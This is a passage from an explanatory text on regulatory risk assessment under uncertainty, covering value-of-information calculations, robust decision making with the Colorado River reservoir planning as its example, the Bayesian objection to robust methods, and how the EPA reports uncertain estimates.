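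Scientists have little practice with such a rule. The National Academies committee pointed out that research has no natural end point, and that an agency that cuts it short to meet a deadline can expect opponents to call its decision unscientific. The committee compared a slow assessment to a doctor's late diagnosis, which can harm the patient even if it is correct. The stress of waiting may also harm residents, and staff who spend years on one chemical have less time for others. Officials who never list their options can always find a scientific reason to do another study.

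The EPA spends substantial resources on deciding whether a chemical is a "known" or only a "likely" human carcinogen, but in many programs it then estimates and regulates the risk in the same way. The committee saw no reason to settle such cases unless someone could explain at the start why the distinction mattered. Planning can save a lot of work, as in one EPA assessment where reviewers of the plan found that more than a third of the possible analyses were unnecessary.

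### Sensitivity analysis

Assessors can use *sensitivity analysis* to find out which uncertainties could change a choice. They start with a base case in which they treat every quantity as exactly known, then change the quantities and see how the result changes. For a *tornado diagram*, they vary one quantity at a time over its plausible range, hold the others fixed, and draw a bar for the range of results. They order the bars from widest at the top to narrowest, so the chart looks like a tornado.

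In the town's base case, the solvent causes 20 cancers per million people, residents drink 1.5 liters of water a day, and a $2 million filter removes 90 percent of the solvent. The town of 50,000 then expects one cancer if nobody acts. The filter prevents 0.9 of a cancer, which is worth $9 million at $10 million per case, so its net benefit is $7 million. These are the bars of the diagram:

| Quantity | Range | Net benefit of the filter |
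|---|---|---|
| Potency | 1 to 100 cancers per million | −$1.6 million to $43 million |
| Water consumption | 1 to 2 liters a day | $4 million to $10 million |
| Price of the filter | $4 million to $1 million | $5 million to $8 million |
| Share of solvent removed | 80 to 95 percent | $6 million to $7.5 million |

Only the potency can make the filter cost more than it is worth, so it is the quantity to study further. But this result depends on the base case. If the assessors had started from a potency of 8 per million, the filter would prevent only $3.6 million worth of cancer, and a price of $4 million would be too high. The Institute of Medicine committee warned that such interactions greatly complicate the analysis.

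Sensitivity measures can also account for the decision directly. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) ranks uncertain quantities by the chance that learning their true value would change the decision, and by how much that knowledge would be worth.

### The value of information

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. The Institute of Medicine committee gave the example of a company division choosing between a safe option that earns $500,000 and a risky one that earns $1 million if some event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. The event has a 40 percent chance, so the risky option earns $400,000 on average and the division should take the safe one.

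Suppose the division could find out in advance whether the event will occur. It would take the risky option 40 percent of the time and the safe one 60 percent of the time, and earn on average

0.4 × $1,000,000 + 0.6 × $500,000 = $700,000.

That is $200,000 more than it can expect without the information, so it should pay up to $200,000 to find out. This amount is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). In general, if NB(a, θ) is the net benefit of option a when the unknown facts are θ, and E is the average weighted by probability,

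EVPI = E[maxₐ NB(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)].

In the first term, the decision-maker learns the facts and then picks the best option given those facts. In the second, the decision-maker has to choose before learning them, and so picks the option that is best on average.

The $200,000 is also the expected *regret* of the safe option. Regret is how much worse the chosen option turned out than the best option for the future that occurred. If the division chooses the safe option, its regret is zero when the event does not occur and $500,000 when it does. The event has a probability of 0.4, so the expected regret is 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000. Regret can also guide a choice when nobody has probabilities, but here the division does.

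The two figures match because the expected regret of any option is the average result with perfect information minus the average result of that option. For the safe option this is $700,000 − $500,000 = $200,000, and for the risky one it is $700,000 − $400,000 = $300,000. The $700,000 is the same in both calculations, so the option with the best average result also has the smallest expected regret. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) uses the general form of this identity, which is that EVPI equals the smallest expected regret among the available options.

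Real studies are imperfect, so their worth is the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI). If Y is the result of the study,

EVSI = E[maxₐ E[NB(a, θ) | Y]] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)].

Suppose the division can buy a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the event occurs. The forecast will predict the event 44 percent of the time. When it does, the event has a 73 percent chance of occurring, and the risky option is worth about $727,000. When it doesn't, the division takes the safe option. The division then averages $600,000, compared with $500,000 without the forecast, so the forecast is worth $100,000. A forecast that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because even when it predicts the event, the chance rises only from 40 to 50 percent, and the risky option is then no better than the safe one.

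The *expected value of including uncertainty* (EVIU) is what a decision-maker gains by taking known uncertainties into account instead of treating a central estimate as certain. The median estimate in the town's Tier 3 analysis is 0.05 extra cancers. An official who treated that as certain would reject the filter, because it would cost $2 million and prevent only $450,000 worth of cancer. But the filter prevents about 1.36 cancers on average, and the EVIU is the resulting net benefit of $11.6 million.

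Perfect information is worth much less to the town. It would only save the town from buying a filter it doesn't need, which would lose it $2 million if the solvent is harmless and $1.55 million if its potency is low. Weighted by their probabilities, these losses add up to about $1.3 million. The Institute of Medicine committee thought that when the EVIU greatly exceeds the EVPI, analysts can more easily justify going ahead with the evidence they have. If the cancers would be spread evenly over 70 years, waiting ten years for the filter would forgo about $1.9 million in benefits on average, so the town would be better off buying it now than waiting that long for a perfect study, even a free one.

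### Could perfect information change the decision?

Most agencies won't do these calculations often, so the 2013 committee offered a simpler test in *Synthesis and Recommendations*, the closing chapter of its National Academies report. The test is whether perfect information could change the decision, for instance whether knowing the exact dose-response curve would lead to a different regulation. If not, further analysis isn't worth doing, although the committee thought some description of uncertainty was always important.

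The fine-particle rule that cost $1 billion a year fails this test, because its benefits exceeded its costs by every expert's estimate. The town's filter passes, because proof that the solvent is harmless would save $2 million. But waiting ten years for that proof would be a mistake. The test can therefore show that an analysis is useless, but not that it is worth doing.

Information that helps a decision may not interest scientists. The National Academies committee imagined a rule against an outdated technology, where a small survey of how many businesses still used it might be worth more than a large and important scientific study. Yokota and colleagues (2004) found something similar when they analyzed an EPA program that asked the makers of 23 chemicals for data on risks to children. According to the Institute of Medicine, they showed that decisions about toxicity tests depend on knowing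 the level of exposure and the cost of controlling it.

Formal calculations were still rare in environmental regulation when the committees wrote. Imperfect information is hard to value, few officials know the method, and analysts have to predict how an official would respond to each possible result. The National Research Council committee added that the parties may not agree on how to interpret new evidence. The Institute of Medicine committee thought that the EPA would struggle to defend the subjective assumptions in public, which a private company doesn't have to do.

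The 2009 committee therefore recommended formal calculations only for decisions with very high stakes, good numbers and clear rules for choosing. For most other decisions, it wanted a structured argument about what a study might find, how officials would respond and what their response would improve. Health researchers have gone further with formal calculations. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) uses them to compare the value of resolving different uncertainties about treatments.

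### Disputed probabilities and hidden tails

A more basic difficulty is that the calculation needs probabilities, and people may disagree about those. Suppose one adviser tells the company that the event has a 10 percent chance and another says 90 percent. Perfect information is worth $50,000 on either figure. But if the true probability is somewhere in between, perfect information could be worth as much as $250,000, because at 50 percent the division has no basis for choosing an option.

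Iskandar recommends calculating the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) under every probability that the evidence allows, which shows whether the disagreement about the probability matters. If perfect information costs $40,000, the company should buy it at any probability from 10 to 90 percent. At $300,000 it should never buy it, and at $100,000 the answer depends on the disputed probability, which this method can't settle. Iskandar proves that the lowest EVPI always occurs at one of the extreme distributions, but the highest may lie between them. In one worked example, checking only the original distributions gave a maximum of £349, while the true maximum was £514.

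A low-tier analysis can also miss a small chance of a very high risk, like the 10 percent chance that the risk was 1 in 1,000, which dominated Freudenburg's calculation. For an event that would kill a million people, a safeguard was worth $10 million using the most likely estimate of the risk but about $1 billion using the full calculation. Suppose the safeguard costs $200 million. Assessors who start from the most likely estimate and allow for an error of a factor of ten value the safeguard at up to $100 million. They conclude that no plausible estimate justifies it and wrongly end the analysis.

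The assessors could have noticed the problem without a full probability distribution. A Tier 2 analysis with an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 would have valued the safeguard at $10 billion and shown that they couldn't stop yet. They would then have had to ask whether the high figure had more than about a 2 percent chance of being right, the point at which the safeguard pays for itself. Because the stopping rule depends on the bounds, assessors who set them too narrowly will stop too soon, while those who accept every extreme figure proposed will hardly ever stop.

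### Weak analysis and paralysis

Tiering could give officials who expect an unwelcome answer from a thorough study an excuse to do a simple one. Under the National Academies committee's principles, assessors, officials and affected parties should discuss the level of detail at the start and define terms such as "best estimate" and "plausible upper bound". The committee also warned against skipping formal analysis of other uncertainties because one is hard to quantify. These steps make weak analysis easier to spot, but the committee didn't say who could overrule an agency that relied on it.

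The National Academies' 2013 committee cited Goldstein (2011), who argued that the EPA's quantitative analyses can be more extensive than officials need and may not benefit public health. The committee largely agreed, but replied that complex analysis is still appropriate when it is relevant to the decision. It also thought that describing unresolved uncertainties openly could make it harder for people to use them to justify delay.

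Parties to a dispute can sometimes agree to act without settling the science. In the early 1980s, environmentalists and industry groups disagreed about how thoroughly to clean up polychlorinated biphenyls, a group of toxic chemicals, around leaking electrical transformers. Environmentalists wanted a limit of about 5 parts per million, the lowest level that tests could detect, while several industry groups considered 50 safe. Both positions had some scientific support. The National Research Council committee reported that the two sides eventually preferred a workable policy to an endless argument, agreed on 25, and persuaded the EPA and Congress to adopt it. The compromise ended the delay without establishing that 25 parts per million was safe.

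The same committee thought that in some cases even the most sophisticated analysis would only obscure the problem. Its example was the possibility that greenhouse gases could shut down the ocean circulation that warms northern Europe. The probability and consequences were too poorly understood to give a useful number, so the committee suggested identifying the important issues and perhaps studying a few scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

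## Deciding when no probabilities can be agreed

The 1996 National Research Council committee also doubted that analysts could supply a useful probability in cases other than the Atlantic circulation. It cited an Academy panel's conclusion that nobody could scientifically predict the chance of people breaking into a nuclear waste repository over 10,000 years. The 2013 Institute of Medicine committee called such uncertainty "deep" and defined it as uncertainty that more research is unlikely to reduce before a decision is due, so whether uncertainty counts as deep depends partly on the deadline.

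British officials faced such a deadline in the mid-1980s, during the outbreak of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). Manufacturers prepared vaccines using serum from calf fetuses, and officials had to decide whether to suspend childhood vaccination. Nobody knew whether cows passed the infection to their calves, whether any vaccine was contaminated, or what dose would harm a child. Experiments would take two or three years, and without vaccination, diphtheria and whooping cough would almost certainly return in the meantime. Officials continued the program, and no outbreak from the vaccines followed. Michael Rawlins, who later described the case, thought they had reached the right conclusion, though perhaps not for the right reasons.

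The idea is much older than the term. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that people treat the two differently. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black has less than a one-third chance. But many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think black has more than a one-third chance. No single probability for black fits both choices. These people seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

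In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation defined uncertainty as deep when analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The Institute of Medicine committee quoted this definition, which is broader than Knight's idea because it also covers disagreement between people. For example, two people could agree on every probability and still face deep uncertainty because one values a river for irrigation and the other for its fish.

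### Matching methods to uncertainties

The Institute of Medicine committee drew up a table of the methods that suit each kind of uncertainty, depending on what the law lets the EPA consider. In shortened form:

| Kind of uncertainty | Health only | Availability of technology | Costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability | Safety factors if there are few data, statistical distributions if there are more | Statistics | Statistics |
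| Model and parameter uncertainty | Expert judgment and safety factors if there are few data, expert elicitation and probability distributions if there are more | Expert elicitation and judgment | Expert judgment |
| Deep uncertainty | Scenarios and robust methods | Scenarios and robust methods | Scenarios and robust methods |

Analysts use robust methods to find a *robust option*, one with acceptable results across many plausible futures. They study variability to find out which groups differ and by how much, and model and parameter uncertainty to see how the results change with the assumptions. Under deep uncertainty, they describe various bad outcomes and ask whether a proposed solution would prevent them.

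In a note to the table, the committee added that variability, model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty can also be deep. Deep uncertainty, the bottom row, is therefore a degree of uncertainty rather than a separate kind, and an agency can't choose a method just by naming the kind of uncertainty it has.

Analysts can treat hurricane strikes on a city as ordinary variability and estimate their frequency from past storms, as long as the underlying pattern is stable. According to the Institute of Medicine, the US Army Corps of Engineers estimated that New Orleans would have a Category 4 hurricane once in 100 years. Yet Hurricane Betsy had almost reached Category 5 in the Gulf of Mexico in 1965, before weakening and striking Louisiana, and Camille had hit neighboring Mississippi as a Category 5 storm in 1969. Statisticians have better methods for rare extremes, but these also assume a stable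 pattern. If the pattern has changed, the historical record is a poor guide however well they analyze it. The committee thought analysts might be unable to tell whether they were dealing with rare events in a stable pattern or with a pattern that had changed.

The committee admitted it had no working test for when a disagreement about models becomes deep. It suggested that agencies could sometimes use both traditional analysis and robust methods, but gave no rule for what to do when the two lead to different choices.

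The National Research Council's 1996 committee had used a different test for when to leave out probabilities. It thought formal analysis might not help if scientists knew too little about the basic processes behind a risk, or about whether the risk existed at all. For a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, it suggested scenarios without probabilities. Taken literally, the second condition would also rule out the useful probabilities that the EPA's 12 experts gave for whether fine particles cause deaths.

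### Robust decision making, step by step

A scenario describes events that could plausibly happen. Analysts work out what each option would lead to in each scenario, without asking which scenario is most likely. The Institute of Medicine committee discouraged attaching probabilities to scenarios. It also warned that using scenarios this way tends to favor cautious options, because a robust option has to do reasonably well even in the worst case. Full protection against that case may be wasteful. The committee noted that the Defense Department had moved from worst-case scenarios toward more likely ones, which requires some view of what is likely.

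*Robust decision making*, a method that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses computers to examine thousands of scenarios, whereas people can think through only a handful. The example of the invented town with solvent in its well can illustrate the steps on a small scale.

Participants first agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties, and choose a model that connects them. The town's options are to do nothing, buy the $2 million filter that removes 90 percent of the solvent, or drill a new well for $10 million.

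Analysts then assess every option in every future. This example needs only three futures: one in which the solvent is harmless, and two in which it causes either 0.05 or five cancers if nobody acts. The total cost of an option is its price plus $10 million for each cancer it fails to prevent.

Next, they calculate the regret of each option in each future, measured here as extra cost. If C(a, s) is the total cost of option a in future s, the regret is

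R(a, s) = C(a, s) − minᵦ C(b, s),

where b runs over all the options. In millions of dollars, the results are:

| Option | Regret if harmless | Regret at low potency | Regret at high potency | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 43 | 43 |
| Filter | 2 | 1.55 | 0 | 2 |
| New well | 10 | 9.5 | 3 | 10 |

The *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the filter. Abraham Wald's older rule is to choose the option with the best worst result. That is also the filter, whose worst result is $7 million. Both rules depend entirely on extremes, so analysts often instead count the futures in which an option's regret stays below some limit.

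The analysts then look for the conditions in which an option fails. Real studies can have dozens of uncertain quantities, and a computer program searches for a simple rule that separates failures from successes. In the town, the only uncertain quantity is potency. Doing nothing costs at least $2 million more than the filter if potency exceeds about 9 cancers per million people. Residents can argue about whether potency might be above 9 instead of trying to agree on its exact value.

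Finally, participants revise the options. The filter leaves half a cancer case unprevented at the high potency, so someone may suggest the $3 million pipeline from the neighboring town, which would prevent every case. The pipeline's regret is never more than $3 million. Adding it to the list raises the filter's largest regret to $4 million, so the pipeline becomes the minimax choice. The analysts can repeat the process with more options or a wider range of futures.

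### An application on the Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large dams on the Colorado River, used a version of this approach to plan how to operate its reservoirs after 2026. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why the agency avoided probabilities (DMDU stands for "decision making under deep uncertainty"). Researchers expect the river to carry less water, but don't agree on how much less or how soon. The calculated chance that a reservoir will fall too low therefore depends heavily on which set of simulated futures analysts use. Officials may overlook a real danger if analysts assume too much water, or impose needless cuts if analysts assume too little.

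The Bureau tested each alternative in 1,200 futures from 2027 to 2060, which it made by combining 400 sequences of streamflow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It measured robustness as the percentage of futures in which an alternative met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Below 3,490 feet, the lake is too low for its dam to generate power.

A machine learning program then searched 15 measures of streamflow for the one that best predicted failure. One alternative, called Supply Driven, was likely to miss the Lake Powell goal if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten years. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The river averaged 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021, so the alternative would probably fail if the recent drought were repeated. Officials could know this without agreeing on how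 likely a repeat was.

The draft contained more than 100 such analyses, covering 17 resources such as fish, electricity and air quality. The Bureau also opened a website where people could design and test their own operating rules. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. Their work helped shape one of the official alternatives.

Castle, Fleck and colleagues, who have experience with the river's problems, praised the analysis in their public comments as a new way to compare policies when nobody knows how much water there will be. Other specialists complained that the proposed cuts were too small for some scenarios and that the flow estimates didn't allow for future scarcity caused by climate change, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*. About half of the Bureau's sequences were drier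 than the average since 1988, so part of the dispute may be about how dry a future to plan for. The final impact statement also used 400 sequences, according to Callihan's *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* (2026).

The method can't produce a robust option where none exists. In critically dry futures, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilize the reservoirs, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026). The case is good evidence that an agency can use the method for a large, disputed decision. It is much harder to test whether the method leads to better decisions than a conventional forecast would.

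### Monitoring, triggers and dates for review

Some options are robust because officials can change them later. In *adaptive management*, officials take a first step, monitor what happens, and decide in advance which results will trigger further action. The Institute of Medicine committee thought that a decision nobody revisits is riskier than one that officials review regularly. It wanted each plan to state which uncertainties researchers were studying and when officials would review the decision. The EPA's diesel rule, with its feasibility review in 1999, was a simple example. The new Colorado River rules are meant to be temporary, partly so that the government can learn from using them.

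An earlier Bureau study, completed in 2012, tested adaptive plans for the river in 23,508 futures. Each year a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set thresholds, the manager adopted the next measure on a list, such as water conservation, reuse or desalination. In futures with a declining water supply, the most reliable plans cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A plan that put more weight on the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion, but was less successful at keeping Lake Mead above the critical level.

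A follow-up analysis compared adaptive plans with two fixed ones. Keeping current management led to high regret in dry futures, and adopting every measure led to high regret in wet ones. The adaptive plans balanced these risks better, but they still did too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because a few years of low flow don't reliably predict the following decades. More sensitive triggers prevented more shortages but made the final cost harder to predict.

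Adaptive management also depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a policy's effects are irreversible or very costly to undo, the Institute of Medicine committee thought it might be wrong to rely on average results and better to give extra weight to the bad outcomes. A trigger is also of little use if there is no clear warning before the harm occurs.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians hold that a rational person gives every possibility a probability, updates it as evidence arrives, and chooses the option with the best average result. On this view, people who use robust methods still rely on probabilities but don't state them.

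Part of the objection is that choosing scenarios already weights them. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), 100 of its 400 sequences came from a set that combined a drying trend with large swings in flow, and 50 from a reconstruction of a 16th-century drought. Before sampling from another set of 5,600, the agency removed 996 very wet sequences because it considered the high flows dubious and didn't want them to make the whole collection wetter. Removing them may be sensible, but it is a judgment about what is likely. The robustness score also counts every future once, so it equals the probability of success for someone who thinks all 1,200 futures are equally likely.

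The mix of futures can determine which option looks best. Suppose the first plan meets its goal in every wet future and 20 percent of dry ones, while the second meets it in 70 percent of wet futures and 60 percent of dry ones. If half the futures are dry, the second plan scores higher, at 65 percent to 60. If a quarter are dry, the first scores higher, at 80 percent to 67.5.

Minimax regret doesn't involve counting futures, but a single extreme future can decide the result if analysts include it. If the town's analysts leave out the high-potency future, doing nothing has no regret in either remaining future, so the rule is to do nothing.

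The objection's other main claim is that any coherent choice implies probabilities. Suppose the town's solvent is either harmless or highly potent, and p is the chance that it is highly potent. Buying the filter is better on average than doing nothing if 43p is greater than 2(1 − p), that is, if p is above about 4 percent. A town that buys the filter therefore acts as if the chance were at least that high. British officials likewise acted as if the chance of spreading BSE through vaccines was low enough to accept. More generally, Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected value, on some scale of value, using a single set of probabilities. Bayesians conclude that officials should state their probabilities openly so that others can criticize them.

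People who violate the conditions can make odd choices. Suppose a reservoir would bring benefits of $10 million in a wet future and nothing in a dry one, while a conservation program would bring $4 million in a wet future and $5 million in a dry one. The largest regret is $5 million for the reservoir and $6 million for conservation, so minimax regret favors the reservoir. Now add a desalination plant worth nothing in a wet future and $8 million in a dry one. The largest regrets become $8 million for the reservoir, $6 million for conservation and $10 million for the plant, so the choice switches to conservation. Adding the plant changes the choice between the other two options even though the rule ranks the plant last, so an official who controlled the list of options could manipulate the result.

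### Replies, including imprecise probabilities

Savage's proof doesn't establish which probabilities to use. One official could act consistently on a chance of 1 in a billion and another on 1 in 1,000, with no evidence for either figure. Members of a group may each be consistent and still disagree, and every way of combining experts' estimates has drawbacks. These are strong objections when the decision maker is a public agency. The Bureau could have stated a single probability, but only by picking one set of futures over others that researchers couldn't rank.

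Another reply is that the consistency conditions are too strict. They require people to be able to compare any two options, and they rule out the preference for known odds that Ellsberg described. Heal and Millner (2017) argue that uncertainty about climate change and biodiversity loss may be too far-reaching for the standard theory to capture people's preferences about it. They think models that let people express a lack of confidence in their information may be better for such decisions.

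With *imprecise probabilities*, people give a range, or a set of probability distributions, instead of a single figure. Suppose the town's residents agree only that the chance of high potency is between 2 and 30 percent, and that the solvent is otherwise harmless. Compared with doing nothing, the filter's average result then ranges from a loss of $1.1 million to a gain of $11.5 million. The residents could choose the option whose largest *expected* regret is smallest, which is the filter, at $1.1 million. If they could agree that the chance was at least 5 percent, the filter would be better at every probability in the range and they wouldn't need a special rule.

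Ranges answer part of the Bayesian objection because they make the weights visible, but someone still has to choose their endpoints. If residents lower the bottom of the range from 5 percent to 2 percent, the choice again depends on the rule they adopt.

Analysts can also leave the probabilities until last. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, recommends starting with a wide range of ethical and scientific views, then finding which differences between them change the ranking of the options. Similarly, the follow-up to the 2012 Colorado study found that the measures under consideration would probably be insufficient if the chance of a severe decline in supply was around 30 percent. The parties then only have to agree whether the chance is that high, which is much easier than agreeing on a full set of probabilities.

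Likelihood still matters to the final choice under this approach. The Bayesians are right that a robustness score includes judgments about likelihood, so an agency should publish how it chose and counted its futures, as the Bureau did. The objection applies less to the finding about ten-year droughts, which describes the conditions in which an alternative fails instead of how often it fails. But the Bureau set the threshold by checking predictions against the same 1,200 futures, so different futures could have produced a different threshold.

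### Later estimates for the Atlantic circulation

Researchers later asked experts for probabilities of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, an event that the 1996 committee had thought unsuitable for such estimates. In *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation to climate change*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2007) interviewed 12 climate scientists. Eight of them gave a probability clearly above zero that warming of 4 degrees Celsius by 2100 would trigger a collapse, and three of those eight put it above 40 percent.

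In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists for probability ranges instead of single figures. The questions covered five possible upheavals, including a major change in the Atlantic circulation and the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. From these ranges, they calculated that the chance of triggering at least one of the five was at least 16 percent with 2 to 4 degrees of warming, and at least 56 percent above 4 degrees.

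The 1996 committee was therefore too pessimistic when it called scenarios without probabilities the best that analysts could do. A scenario alone can't give an official a reason to take collapse seriously, but learning that most of the 12 specialists saw a real chance of it would have. The committee did have good reason to distrust a single number, because the specialists' estimates ranged from about zero to more than 40 percent and an average would have hidden that disagreement. The 2007 interviewers also used a scenario where it helped most. They specified the amount of warming, which depends partly on future policy, and asked the scientists only how the ocean would respond.

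## Reporting uncertain estimates without false precision

An average of the specialists' estimates for the Atlantic circulation would have been an example of *false precision*, which means presenting an estimate as more exact or certain than the evidence allows. An agency can do this even when all its numbers are correct.

### The Clean Air Interstate Rule

In March 2005 the EPA ordered 28 eastern states to cut the sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from power plants, that drift across their borders. To estimate the benefits, analysts predicted how far emissions would fall, how air quality would change, how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent, and how much people would pay to avoid them. According to the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Clean Air Interstate Rule* (2005), the rule would prevent about 17,000 premature deaths in 2015 and bring about $100 billion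 in benefits that year, with 5th and 95th percentiles of $26 billion and $210 billion.

This 90 percent range accounts only for sampling error. It leaves out errors in the predictions of emissions and air quality, and doubt about whether fine particles cause deaths.

As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the predictions of emissions and air quality are together within a factor of two of the truth. If all the errors are independent and follow a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range widens to between $21 billion and $260 billion. The published range then has about an 83 percent chance of containing the true figure.

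Doubt about whether fine particles cause deaths matters more. The EPA also ran the calculation using answers from the five experts in its pilot elicitation on fine particles. The average estimate ranged from about 3,000 to 23,000 deaths prevented, depending on the expert, and the 5th percentile was zero for all five, compared with 6,000 in the main analysis.

The EPA disclosed these limits in the same chapter as the range, but anyone who copies the range into a memo or news story can easily leave out the explanation.

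In this case the narrow range probably didn't affect the decision, because the agency put the cost to society at $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion a year and even the most skeptical expert's answers implied average benefits of about $16 billion. The same method could mislead officials about a rule whose benefits and costs are closer. When Krutilla and colleagues applied the later panel's judgments to several air rules, their 90 percent interval for the cost per life saved included the possibility that a rule would save nobody.

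Treating emissions as known also prevents anyone from working out whether better emissions data would be worth paying for. The 2009 National Academies committee found a more extreme case in the EPA's 2004 analysis of off-road diesel engines. The agency reported some benefits to six significant digits, and its table of the main sources of uncertainty omitted emissions. For a benefit of $50 billion, six digits imply that the agency knows the total to the nearest $100,000. The committee wanted results to have no more significant digits than the least precise input.

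### Even treatment and fixed terms

The committee advised treating uncertainty as consistently as possible across every part of an assessment and every option. Otherwise, the part that analysts study most carefully looks the least certain, even next to a part that looks exact only because nobody examined it. The committee didn't expect perfect consistency, because it accepted that even experts can't quantify some uncertainties. Where a range has to leave something out, the agency could at least say so next to the range, for instance with the label "range for sampling error only".

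The committee also wanted the EPA to fix the meaning of terms such as "best estimate". In the invented town with solvent in its well, there was a 40 percent chance of no extra cancers, a 30 percent chance of 0.05 and a 30 percent chance of 5. An assessor could honestly give any of these as the best estimate:

| Meaning of "best estimate" | Extra cancers | Value of the cancers a filter would prevent |
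|---|---|---|
| The most likely value | 0 | Nothing |
| The median | 0.05 | $450,000 |
| The average | About 1.5 | $13.6 million |

The filter costs $2 million, so whether it looks worthwhile depends on a definition that the town's officials may never see.

The term "plausible upper bound" is just as ambiguous. For years the EPA reported an upper 95 percent bound on a carcinogen's potency, but the bound covered only the statistical error in fitting a curve to the animal data. Readers who thought it covered all the uncertainty could be surprised when a new study raised it, because more research seemed to have increased the uncertainty.

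Assessors also often choose a high value for each of several quantities and multiply them together. Suppose three independent quantities are equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale. If the assessor uses the 95th percentile of each, the product is at about the 99.8th percentile, so the chance that the true value exceeds this "upper bound" is about 1 in 450 rather than 1 in 20. In real assessments, the distributions are seldom known well enough to say which percentile the result represents.

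### Comparing two uncertain risks

Comparisons can mislead even when both estimates come with ranges that reflect their uncertainty. The National Academies committee gave the example of two independent risks, each with a median of 10 and a geometric standard deviation of 3, which means each true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 3 of the median. The risks could be, for example, yearly deaths from a pollutant and from the chemical that would replace it.

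The 90 percent range for each risk runs from 1.6 to 61. On a logarithmic scale the standard deviation of each is ln 3, or 1.0986, and the standard deviation of their ratio is

√(1.0986² + 1.0986²) = 1.554.

The ratio has a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.078 to 12.9. The top of the range is e raised to the power 1.645 × 1.554, and the bottom is 1 divided by that number. The top is about 165 times the bottom, compared with 37 times for each risk alone.

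There is about a 66 percent chance that one of the two risks is more than twice the other, and nobody knows which. An assessor who looked only at the medians would report that the risks are equal. The committee thought it more useful to report the probability that a given risk is the larger of the two, which here is 50 percent.

Whether two risks are equal or only have the same uncertain estimate matters a good deal when deciding whether to do more research. It may not matter to officials who have to choose today, because either way they have no reason to prefer one option. Each risk averages about 18 deaths a year, which is above the median because of the high values. If officials can remove only one risk, they prevent about 18 deaths a year on average by picking blindly, and about 29 if they first learn which is larger. If the risks were equal, more research would not help them choose.

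The range is narrower if the two estimates share a source of error. Suppose both come from rat studies, and 90 percent of the uncertainty (variance on the logarithmic scale) is about how to convert rat doses to human ones. That error affects both risks equally and cancels out of their ratio, so the ratio's 90 percent range is only 0.45 to 2.2. But the committee thought most errors in such comparisons would be independent, particularly when officials compare health benefits with costs.

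### What a decision document should contain

The 2013 National Academies committee recommended what the EPA should report about uncertainty in its *decision documents*. These are the papers that staff send to the official who decides, and the ones that announce the decision. The left-hand column below lists the items the committee asked for, and the right-hand column applies them to the town.

| Required content | What the town's document could state |
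|---|---|
| Which uncertainties exist in the health estimate, and which need attention | Specialists see a 60 percent chance that the solvent causes cancer in people, and disagree about its potency |
| Uncertainties in costs and benefits, in terms that both experts and non-experts can follow | The filter could cost between $1 million and $4 million |
| Which uncertainties can be reduced soon | Bids from contractors would settle the price. A study of the solvent would take ten years |
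| How the uncertainties affected the decision | They didn't change it. Even at $4 million, the filter is worth buying if the chance that the solvent causes cancer is above 18 percent |

The committee also wanted each document to state explicitly that uncertainty is inherent in science. This is probably the least useful item, because the statement would be the same in every document. The last row of the table is the most useful, because a reader can check it and argue with it.

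The Institute of Medicine committee noted that the EPA tended to place its uncertainty analyses in appendices and leave the ranges out of summary tables. The committee suggested short summaries with links to the full details. It also acknowledged that there was no definitive research on the best way to communicate uncertainty, and asked the EPA to fund some.

### Words for probabilities

Many organizations prefer to express probabilities in words rather than numbers, partly to avoid false precision, according to *Verbal probabilities* (2019). But people interpret the words very differently. The Institute of Medicine described a survey in which senior members of the EPA's Science Advisory Board gave the probabilities they attached to "likely" and "not likely" when discussing whether a substance causes cancer. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied among members by a factor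 of more than 10,000. The highest they would call "not likely" varied by a factor of more than 100,000, and the two sets of answers overlapped.

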